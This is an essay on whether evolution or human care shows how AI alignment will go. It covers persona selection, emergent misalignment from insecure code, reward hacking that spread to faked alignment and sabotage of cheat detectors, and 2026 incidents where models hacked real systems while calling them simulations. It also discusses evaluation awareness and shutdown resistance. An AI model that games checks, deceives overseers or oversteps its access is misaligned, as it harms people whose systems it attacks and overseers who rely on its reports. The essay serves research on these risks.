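The penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty over trillions of words. To do well, the network has to represent what people want, because that affects what they do next. It learns about betrayal as well as kindness from human text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model that had only learned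 to predict text wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference.

Next, developers lay text out as a conversation between a user and a character called the Assistant. They train the network on sample conversations and on judgements about which replies are better, to make the Assistant helpful, honest and harmless. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, rewarding the model when its output passes an automatic check.

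In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, Byrnes suggests that each training signal produces its own kind of fault:

| What training rewards | Fault Byrnes expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human text | Any human vice | In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Pleasing human judges | Flattery | A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o praised its users absurdly |
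| Passing an automatic check | Doing whatever satisfies the check | Models broke into real computer systems during exercises in 2026 |
| Pleasing another language model | Tricking the judge | Models claim success on tasks that are hard to check |

Byrnes says he relies on other people's reports of these models, so the table is a rough guide. But it shows why the last kinds of training might erode what the first kind provided. For example, a model rewarded when a program passes its tests can earn that reward by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program.

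### A character drawn from human text

Marks and colleagues compare the network to a novelist. It first learns to write many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This "persona selection model" explains some odd behaviour. When someone asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another version, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. The Assistant also draws on fictional machines. When researchers began a reply for Claude with words about hiding a secret goal, it filled in making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover that Claude's later training probably did not reward.

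Measurements inside networks support this picture. Researchers can find directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and change its behaviour by shifting the activity along them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions appeared within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining and still largely worked after later training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares many characters and finds that their internal representations differ mainly in roughly how much each character resembles the Assistant.

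The Assistant also picks up habits from people in stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser started giving subtly harmful advice after someone insulted him. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. In another experiment, the characters' body language suggested they disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so and helped anyway. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

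The Assistant copied characters more when they resembled it. It even copied people from Yale or Cambridge more than otherwise identical people from less famous universities. On the simplest reading of the persona selection model, stories with no AI in them should have taught the network about some touchy advisers without changing the Assistant's behaviour. Whatever the explanation, good behaviour in training text may have little effect if it comes from characters who are nothing like the Assistant.

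Marks and colleagues don't know whether the network has aims of its own, apart from those of the Assistant character. It may be a simulator with none, so that only the Assistant has aims. Or it may play the Assistant because doing so serves its own aims, in which case the Assistant's kindness would be much weaker evidence of how the whole system would behave with more power.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

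If the Assistant is a character, one bad habit may change how the network represents the whole character. Jan Betley and colleagues found something like this in 2025 when they trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions and 6% of the time to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

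Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write such code. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a malicious Assistant, and a malicious character would be twice as likely as an honest one to write each insecure example. After n examples, the odds of malice are

2ⁿ : 1,000

or about even after ten. If the user has asked for insecure code, an honest teacher would write it too, so the 2 becomes a 1 and the odds never change. Real training is messier. After 6,000 examples, this calculation would leave no doubt at all that the Assistant was malicious, yet most of the model's answers stayed harmless. The network may also consider a sarcastic or careless author.

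Nadaf looked for the malicious character inside a smaller model. He gave the model the same reply twice, once with a note that the speaker was reckless and once with a note that the speaker was careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing this difference throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to an untouched model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. These results are good evidence that the training draws on something the model already had. Removing the difference isn't a practical fix, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In this model, the security-course version of the code produced misaligned answers at least as often as the plain version, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found.

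Other follow-up studies complicate the idea that the model simply takes on the role of a villain. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved just as harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on harmful human-written documents didn't reliably cause the effect, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. What the Assistant does in the training data may therefore matter more than what the network reads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested, and some researchers think broad misbehaviour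 is easier for training to find than the narrow kind.

The spread of bad conduct across situations isn't very human in one respect. Among the schoolchildren Hartshorne and May studied, dishonesty in one situation only weakly predicted dishonesty in another. Perhaps networks learn some of their psychology from fiction, where a villain tends to behave badly in every situation. If good conduct spreads as easily as bad, that would help developers, because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet.

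### Cheating, and breaking into real computers

A model can also produce the bad examples itself. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score, for instance by making a program stop before it reaches the tests it would fail. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with malicious users. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Further training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent.

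Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this spread, even though it still cheated. As with the toddlers who received cubes for helping, a reward's effect on the learner depends on more than the rewarded act.

More serious cases came to light in 2026. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model was told to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to buy a phone number to register an email address, then found a free email service instead. It used the address to publish malicious software in a public library of code, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a real security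 company's database.

Throughout the episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was all a simulation. The investigators reran the episode from various points with clearer evidence that the systems were real, but the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the episode were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It resembles what some obedient participants in Milgram's experiment said afterwards, that they had believed the learner wasn't really being harmed.

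The other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as severe. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use, but it is weak evidence of how models behave under temptation, because few of those transcripts are likely to have involved a similar one. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on in a separate exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs in that exercise, or about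 21%.

Testing before release hadn't given much warning. In June, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an existing model. In September, in the documentation for Mythos 5's successor, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

### Do a model's values stay the same?

Unlike a person, who has one upbringing, the Assistant may inherit its values from fragments of many speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that this could make it a patchwork that values things nobody intended. If so, its behavior might depend heavily on which fragment a situation brings out, roughly as situationists believe people's behavior depends on their circumstances.

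There are signs of this. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but in a simulated business it fixed prices and found reasons to justify it. Many of the Swiss students who led groups also broke a rule they had endorsed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research on models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain words or resembles the bad training data. More training on harmless material hid the misbehavior from general tests but did not remove it in those contexts.

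In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment across all contexts. For undetected misalignment that appears in only some contexts, the company claims just that the expected harm is low.

It is also hard to tell how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the documentation of Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves this unclear. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of test transcripts they judged that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. As cheema notes, these numbers don't show whether believing it was being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

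### How far imitation can go

Optimists can fairly point out that none of this amounts to ruthlessness in most situations. In Byrnes's February 2026 dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), an imaginary optimist makes this argument, observing that nearly all the minds anyone has ever seen, human and AI, are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes agrees that a ruthless mind is a very specific thing to expect and that he needs a reason to expect one.

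Byrnes's argument starts from what a superintelligence would have to do, such as found companies or invent new sciences. An AI that acted at random would never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. In imitation, the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. In what he calls consequentialism, it has certain goals and searches for whatever actions will achieve them. A model that imitates people will be about as decent as they are, but Byrnes thinks imitation can't take it far beyond what people already know. He thinks a consequentialist AI could go further, but would be ruthless unless somebody built in a restraint like the social instincts that humans evolved.

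He therefore expects the same outcome whether or not language models keep relying on imitation. If they do, some other kind of AI will overtake them. If developers instead change them until they rely mainly on search, the models will lose the decency they got from us.

In July, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* added an estimate of how much each kind of training contributes. Suppose an untrained network has a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of doing some task, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. In bits of selection, the two contributions are

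log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322

log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how reinforcement learning can matter enormously in practice even if imitation supplies most of what a model learns. One commenter objected that much of what imitation teaches is trivia, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, and that a model's goals may take up very little information. This seems right, and it makes the estimate less reassuring, since ten bits is also enough to pick out the least caring person in a thousand.

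AI research in late 2026 is some evidence against Byrnes's claim about the limits of imitation, because it shows that language models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line.

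Byrnes doesn't deny that. Commenting in July on earlier results in mathematics, he said that experts could quickly understand them with concepts they already had. He compared this to learning a stranger's name rather than spending years on a new subject. His much harder test would seal millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans started with no science and built all of it, and he thinks that today's kind of language model could never do anything similar. To keep errors from piling up, the models would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. In his view, that selection would have to depend on consequences, and over the centuries it would outweigh whatever the models had learned from people.

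The sealed box is a meaningful test, but people also built their sciences by solving one open problem after another, so each new result from the models narrows the gap between what they can do and what Byrnes thinks they can't. A commenter on the dialogue also objected that humans in the box would judge ideas by their consequences without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts, so a good enough imitation of humans might do the same. Byrnes replied that a model studying a thousand people as they learned a branch of mathematics would pick up the mathematics and the usual misconceptions, but not the general ability to make sense of something new.

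The research results don't save the optimist's case either, because nobody knows how much of them is due to imitation. If they are mostly due to reinforcement learning, Byrnes's second route may already have begun. But he also expects more reinforcement learning to make models less decent, and the recent evidence on that is mixed. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, which was better at hacking. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning fell when reinforcement learning included tasks designed to teach good conduct. So reinforcement learning can apparently strengthen restraint as well as weaken it. But 30% is still a high rate, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right this time, so nobody can be sure what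 they would do on the real internet.

### How human does a safe AI have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that AI safety depends on human-like motives. In a 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training will give AIs alien drives and that this will be fatal. He accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that letting a superintelligence with slightly wrong long-term goals optimise the whole future would be disastrous. But he argues that developers can instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist being shut down or seize power.

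This is an easier target, because a refusal only has to work in the dangerous situations that actually come up. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes. Likewise, an AI's sense of honesty could differ from ours in odd cases and still be good enough in practice. On this view, a developer could succeed without reproducing most of what makes humans caring.

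Like Millidge, Carlsmith expects language models to learn human moral concepts from text, though he acknowledges that understanding a value doesn't guarantee caring about it. He stresses that a model learns what people mean by honesty and harmlessness before anyone trains it to be honest or harmless, so its motives are more likely to involve those concepts. Natural selection couldn't build our ancestors' motives around the concept of reproductive success, because they had no such concept.

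He thinks the failures so far look more human than alien, as Barnett and colleagues also argued. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly to complete a task, to protect a value such as harmlessness, or because they had taken on another recognisable character. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue to pursue an utterly strange goal. He also complains that pessimists treat every failure as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

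The 2026 incidents partly fit his description. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task in front of them, and a person could easily make the same excuses as Mythos 5. But few people would attack strangers' computers for hours to finish a practice puzzle, and Byrnes groups such incidents with folk tales about literal-minded genies. Human-like failures can also be serious. Carlsmith minds strangeness mainly because it makes a model's behaviour harder to predict, and he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives.

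The incidents also expose a weakness in his plan, since a firm refusal to attack real companies doesn't protect anyone if the model can reason its way to the false conclusion that a company isn't real. The results for Opus 4.7 are more encouraging, because it went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised its attack.

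## Whether the two existence proofs carry equal weight

Even language models aren't a fully independent case, because they learned from human text. Nearly all the other evidence comes from one species, humans. Their care for others seems strongest when it requires little sacrifice or when evolution has prepared them for it. Apart from parents' care for their children, there are few human examples of care surviving a large difference in power.

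Pessimists also reason from people to machines, so their argument has to pass the same tests.

### One instance each

The two arguments are equally strong logically, because each refutes a universal claim with a counterexample. Couples who use contraception show that training doesn't always instil its own target, at least if natural selection counts as training. The claim that trained minds never come to care about others is false because people do so in nearly every family. One counterexample is enough to refute either claim, so further examples don't strengthen the refutation.

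Neither example shows how likely its outcome is, because humans would refute both universal claims whether 1% or 99% of trained minds came to care about their makers.

A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an October 2023 essay by Jacob Cannell, pointed out that hardly anyone holds either universal claim. Nearly everyone agrees that a model trained by an algorithm that rewards X won't necessarily want X, and almost nobody thinks it couldn't want X. There is probably someone, for example, who understands genetic fitness and tries to maximise it. People disagree about how often a model trained this way would fail catastrophically at X if its makers took no special precautions. The commenter wouldn't give a general figure without knowing the algorithm, but guessed perhaps 50% for the kind that future developers seemed likely to use, and thought evolution too different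 from that kind to be much help.

### Did evolution fail?

Cannell disputes the pessimists' example. He measures evolution's success by roughly how many copies of a species' genes exist, and gives a typical species of great ape a score of 1. Humans then score more than 10,000, since there are about eight billion people and perhaps a quarter of a million chimpanzees. Brains gave people great power to pursue their own goals, and the population exploded. He adds that if intelligence usually wrecked a species' reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species, such as dinosaurs. He thinks pessimists criticise a detail of evolution's design and ignore how well humans have reproduced.

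A commenter called TekhneMakre, who later debated Cannell in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, replied that natural selection doesn't favour large numbers as such. It favours genes that become more common relative to others in the same population. Suppose that carriers of a certain gene have 1% more offspring than everybody else, but the gene also harms the whole population and cuts everyone's offspring by 5% once they all carry it. If a share x of the population has the gene now, and inheritance is simple, the share in the next generation is

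x′ = 1.01x(1 − 0.05x) / [(1.01x + 1 − x)(1 − 0.05x)] = 1.01x / (1 + 0.01x)

The harm affects carriers and non-carriers equally, so it doesn't stop the gene from spreading until everybody has it. Each generation is then 1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96 times as large as the one before. A population of a million that would otherwise have held steady falls to about 16,000 in a hundred generations.

Another commenter objected that relative frequency can't be the right measure, since a gene that took over a population while shrinking it from a million to ten would get a perfect score. Cannell thought the exact measure hardly mattered, because people do well by any reasonable one, and he argued that selection between groups works against such genes. It does, but TekhneMakre is probably right that selection within the species was the main force that shaped people. If relative frequency is the measure, a population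 of eight billion isn't evidence of success. The shares of all the versions of a gene add up to 100% whatever the population's size, so the species as a whole can neither succeed nor fail. We can only ask whether individuals spread their own genes as well as they could, and most men don't, since they have never donated sperm.

Cannell thinks individual failures are irrelevant, because in many species most individuals never reproduce. He also mentions men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, for very little money or even at the risk of prison. TekhneMakre agrees that such men count but thinks they are very rare, and points out that the size of the human population is a poor guide to human goals. People developed technology for their own reasons, and it made them more powerful and helped more of their children survive, whether or not anyone cared about genes. An AI with strange goals might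 similarly make its owners rich for years, because money and good relations with people are useful for almost any goal.

Pessimists expect the boom to end, perhaps when people upload their minds into computers and give up DNA. Cannell calls this circular, because a prediction of doom can't serve as evidence for doom. But what people intend now is evidence about what they will do later, and some already say they would leave their bodies behind at the first opportunity. One reader argued similarly that looking inside an AI and seeing it plot to kill you would be good evidence of a problem, even before it acted.

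It isn't even clear that uploading would count as a failure. The commenter who separated the claims pointed out that history so far fits selection for copies of DNA molecules and selection for copies of the information in them equally well. The two targets would diverge only if people uploaded themselves. AI developers face the same difficulty, since a model's good record in training may fit several targets that diverge later.

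The lack of dinosaur ruins is weak evidence too. Perhaps clever brains seldom destroy a species, or perhaps they hardly ever evolve, in which case there would be no ruins whether or not they were dangerous. We know of one species that developed advanced technology, and it hasn't died out yet. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that the record undermines the common assumption that general intelligence is obviously valuable.

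Cannell's success story is about a whole population, which can do well by evolution's standard even if nearly every individual does badly. He compares a single AI that suddenly took over the world to one medieval person who did so by magic. He gives human genes a 50% to 90% chance of still doing reasonably well in that person's world, which he admits leaves a high risk of doom. He thinks such a takeover is unlikely. But having many AIs adds safety only if they have different faults, and a thousand copies of one model would have the same faults.

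He also sets a low bar for success, which he takes to mean an outcome well short of extinction. He would count a future with a few million humans as a partial success for evolution. By that standard, an AI that kept a few million people alive and did whatever it liked with the rest of the universe would be a partial success for us.

Cannell shows that minds with the wrong goal can serve the original target extremely well for a long time, which pessimists tend to leave out. But he doesn't refute the basic evolution argument. By the end of their debate, TekhneMakre had stopped calling people misaligned with evolution, on the grounds that evolution isn't an agent and has no plans for the future. TekhneMakre instead called people "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue another, which remains true however many people there are.

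### Old wars and new ones

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this weak form of the argument and rejects anything stronger, mainly because better evidence now exists. The essay offers an analogy to war. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but it would be absurd to rely on that fact to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, because almost any direct evidence about the war would be more informative. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, the essay argues, but researchers can now train models and see how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

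The essay also argues that evolution had a much harder task than AI developers do. Evolution shapes genomes, and a genome would have to produce adults who wanted one highly abstract thing, whatever surroundings they grew up in. Developers train the network itself. They would be in evolution's position if they could choose only the network's layout and its learning algorithm's settings, then had to hope that it came to want the right things. Nobody plans to build AI that way, so evolution's failure is very weak evidence that developers will fail.

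This is a strong objection to using evolution to make forecasts, and it helps optimists, since learning changes the connections in a brain roughly as training changes the weights in a network. Pope had already preferred the comparison with learning for similar reasons. One reader of the essay agreed that a person's learning is the better analogy, but thought that experiments on actual language models were better still.

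But the war example counts against both sides. If tests on real models outweigh the evidence from evolution, they also outweigh the evidence from toddlers, adoptive parents and abolitionists. The essay also allows that past wars are a sensible starting point for predicting a war that hasn't begun. A superintelligence is still like that future war, even though today's models are like one already under way. Tests on today's models are probably the best available evidence about a superintelligence, but people can switch these models off.

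### Care that nobody aimed for

Pessimists can also use the optimists' example. Turner considers a person's learning much more informative than evolution, but he describes it as another case in which a mind's values failed to match the signal that trained it. Most people don't want to maximise the activity of their reward circuits. By his count, this mismatch has happened billions of times, each in slightly different conditions.

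He doesn't find this discouraging, because an AI that mainly valued its own reward wouldn't value people. But the mismatch limits what the human example can prove. Somebody who loves dogs shows that learning under reward can produce a mind that cares about dogs. Since nobody chose that outcome in advance and designed the rewards to produce it, the example is little evidence that designers could instill a value they had chosen.

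Parents aim at particular values and often get roughly what they want, but they rely on drives they didn't create, and they can't instill just any value. A parent could probably raise a child to love dogs or to dislike moneylending. Raising one to care about wasps as much as about its own mother would be much harder. Nobody knows whether teaching a new kind of mind to care about humans would be as easy for its developers as teaching a child to love dogs, or as hard as teaching one to care that much about wasps.

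People are therefore good evidence that alignment in the loose sense is possible, but poor evidence that anyone can achieve it in the strict sense. Developers need some alignment in the strict sense too, because they have to control whom an AI cares about. If they reproduced the human process perfectly, the resulting AIs might care about one another the way people do, but treat us the way people treat pigs.

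### Who has to prove what

The evolution argument gives one example of training that went wrong, which is evidence that training can go wrong, while the argument from human care gives examples of training that went well, which are evidence only that it can go well. If several companies build very powerful systems, and any one system could do irreparable harm, all of them have to turn out well. Similarly, an engineer can show that a bridge is dangerous by finding one load it will plausibly carry that would bring it down, but to show that it is safe she has to rule out a collapse under every such load.

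The two arguments have the same logical form, so this asymmetry comes from what people want to use them for. A funder deciding whether to support research on human values needs only a possibility, which the human example provides, but a company deciding whether to release a superintelligence needs far more.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) discusses the standard of proof for such decisions. It notes that going from everyday reliability to that of aviation takes a massive increase in evidence and rigour. One of its tests is whether the simplifications in a safety argument are true enough for the decision being made. The idea that training an AI is like raising a child may be true enough to justify a research grant, but it is not nearly true enough to justify an irreversible release.

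Pessimists who predict near-certain doom also need strong evidence. The *IABIED Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The existence of caring humans doesn't refute this claim, because no human is a superintelligence. But evolution is a single failure, which falls far short of establishing a universal claim, just as one kind person would fall far short of justifying a promise of safety.

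*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into premises, finds a broader version of this reply in the views of the investor Marc Andreessen. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and his argument assumes that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. Whether it is depends on the reference class. The claim is extraordinary if AI is compared with other machines, since no machine has wiped out its makers. But people have wiped out many less intelligent species, usually without wanting to, so the claim is fairly ordinary if the reference class is encounters between more and less capable beings. AI resembles the cases in both classes in some relevant ways, and Andreessen's rule doesn't help to choose between them.

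Pessimists can also argue that optimism requires many things to go right. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* argues that a race to superintelligence ends well only if, among other things, the people who build it use their power wisely and avoid every trap. It is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of this will happen, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that he isn't that optimistic. He expects people to mess up the future even if alignment goes well, and he thinks it is the book's plan that relies too heavily on a single approach.

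If a good outcome requires five things, you need to be about 98% sure of each, given the ones before it, to be 90% sure of them all. Likewise, if doom requires five things, you need to be about 99% sure of each to be 95% sure of doom. The evidence from humans can't justify either level of confidence. But most people would consider a 10% chance of extinction reason enough for a government to refuse permission for a project, so those who want to go ahead have more left to prove.

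### Eight billion people, ten cases

Optimists might answer that they have far more than one success, because about eight billion people are alive and most of them care about somebody. How much this should affect your expectations about a machine depends on how independent these cases are.

Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If n observations each have variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

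σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent observations would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For example, with eight billion people and a correlation of 0.1, m is almost exactly 10. When n is this large, m is about 1/ρ, so it would be about 100 cases at a correlation of 0.01 and about two at 0.5. Adding another eight billion people would barely change m.

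Nobody has measured this correlation, and its size depends on the question. The billions of humans count nearly in full as evidence about how the next baby will turn out, because the baby will have the same kind of brain. They count for much less as evidence about how learning under reward turns out in minds of any design, because they all share one design. Similarly, a million test drives of one model of car tell you little about what another manufacturer will build.

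Even ten independent cases wouldn't justify much confidence. If a quarter of trained minds with different designs failed to care, there would still be about a 6% chance that all ten cared (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

The pessimists' effective sample is also close to one when the argument is about AIs clever enough to understand their training. Only people learned what evolution had selected them for and went on wanting other things. Octopuses, bees and squirrels don't aim at genetic fitness either, and their brains are much more varied than human brains, but they couldn't aim at fitness because they have no concept of it.

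Optimists can find a few more cases in other animals. Birds and mammals, for example, evolved parental care separately, which makes it less likely that care for the weak depends on a quirk of one lineage. But selection favoured parental care in both because the young carry their parents' genes, and no AI shares genes with its makers.

### The chance that an AI shares the mechanism

Most of the disagreement is really about whether AIs will have whatever makes people care. A very simple model makes this clearer. Let s be the chance that an AI shares the relevant human mechanism, r the chance that it cares about people if it does, and b the chance that it cares about them if it doesn't. The overall chance that it cares is

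sr + (1 − s)b

Take r = 0.95 and b = 0.05, again purely as an illustration. Somebody who thinks the mechanism is probably missing and sets s at 0.2 gets

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

Somebody who sets s at 0.8 gets

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

These two people agree completely about humans and about machines unlike us, but one thinks an AI will probably care about people and the other thinks it probably won't.

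Most research on people bears only on r. If further studies of toddlers and twins raised r from 0.95 to 0.99, the first person's estimate would rise from 0.23 to about 0.24. Research on how the brain produces sympathy, and on whether networks develop anything similar, could change the estimate far more because it bears on s.

Optimists can also argue that b is much higher than 0.05. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that any sufficiently intelligent social being may adopt certain norms because they are stable strategies for cooperation and survival, just as unrelated animals sometimes evolve similar bodies. It says that what it calls natural alignment is possible if the evolution of AI is relevantly similar to ours. If b were 0.5, even someone who set s at 0.2 would get 0.59. But strategies for cooperation are most useful among beings who need one another, and a superintelligence might not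 need us. The argument is therefore a better reason to raise b for AIs about as powerful as humans than for the AIs pessimists worry about most.

Language models may raise b in a different way, by learning moral concepts directly from human text. That wouldn't require innate drives, and the models' ordinary behaviour suggests it works to some extent.

The formula also treats the mechanism as something an AI either has or lacks, but the mechanism probably has several parts. An AI with only some of them might be worse than one with none. Byrnes's example was an AI with sympathy but no pride, which might drug people into bliss.

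### Which similarities matter

An estimate of s depends on how similar two very different systems are, and anyone can lengthen the list of similarities or differences to suit their side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' proposals for what makes one analogy better than another and concludes that counting similarities doesn't work. In its example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

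In 1966, Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for an argument from analogy: the two cases should share observable features, those features should be causally connected to the one you want to infer, and there should be no known essential difference between the cases. Paul Bartha's 2010 account concentrates on the connection. You first explain how the known features lead to the further feature in the familiar case, then check whether the new case lacks anything the connection depends on.

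These tests give different results for the different versions of the two arguments:

| Conclusion | What it depends on in the familiar case | Does AI training share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A trained mind may not want its training target | Different inner goals can produce the same successful behaviour | Yes, as the CoinRun agent showed |
| A trained mind almost never gets the values its makers want | Among other things, nobody inspects or corrects the mind along the way | No, though developers do this imperfectly |
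| A trained mind may come to care about people | Innate social drives, shared concepts of self and other, moral concepts from a culture, or some mixture | Language models have the moral concepts, and the rest is uncertain |
| A trained mind will care about people even when it has great power over them | Nobody knows, since few people have passed this test | Nobody knows |

The weak form of the evolution argument is the best supported, because its mechanism is simple and researchers have reproduced it in machines. The enormous differences between evolution and gradient descent don't affect its conclusion, but they do affect the stronger one, because developers can correct a network as it learns.

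It is hard even to spell out the connection in the argument from human care. If Byrnes is right, the critical feature is a set of innate signals that language models lack, and Hesse and Bartha would count that kind of difference as disqualifying. If Millidge is right, the critical features are easier to acquire. We can't use the analogy to settle which of them is right, because we need to know that before we can judge whether the analogy is good.

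The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability or only that it deserves serious investigation. The human case makes caring AI plausible in the second sense, which is all that Turner and Pope asked for in 2022. Optimists who go on to estimate a low risk of extinction need other evidence of how probable caring AI is.

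*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares AI to the motion of rockets, which a beginner has to learn without relying on how things move in everyday life. Even if that comparison is right, people need not give up these analogies altogether, because an analogy can be useful when it leads to a test. In the 1930s, for example, the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually people showed that it did.

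Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning is closer to the present case. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." In 1752, experimenters in France put up an iron rod and drew sparks from a storm cloud. Researchers can run similar small tests on AI, for instance by giving an artificial agent a social reward and seeing whether its concern for others lasts. Fully testing whether that concern survives unchecked power would be much more dangerous. Lightning experiments were dangerous too, and one killed Georg Richmann, a physicist in St Petersburg, in 1753 as he tried to measure the electricity in a storm.
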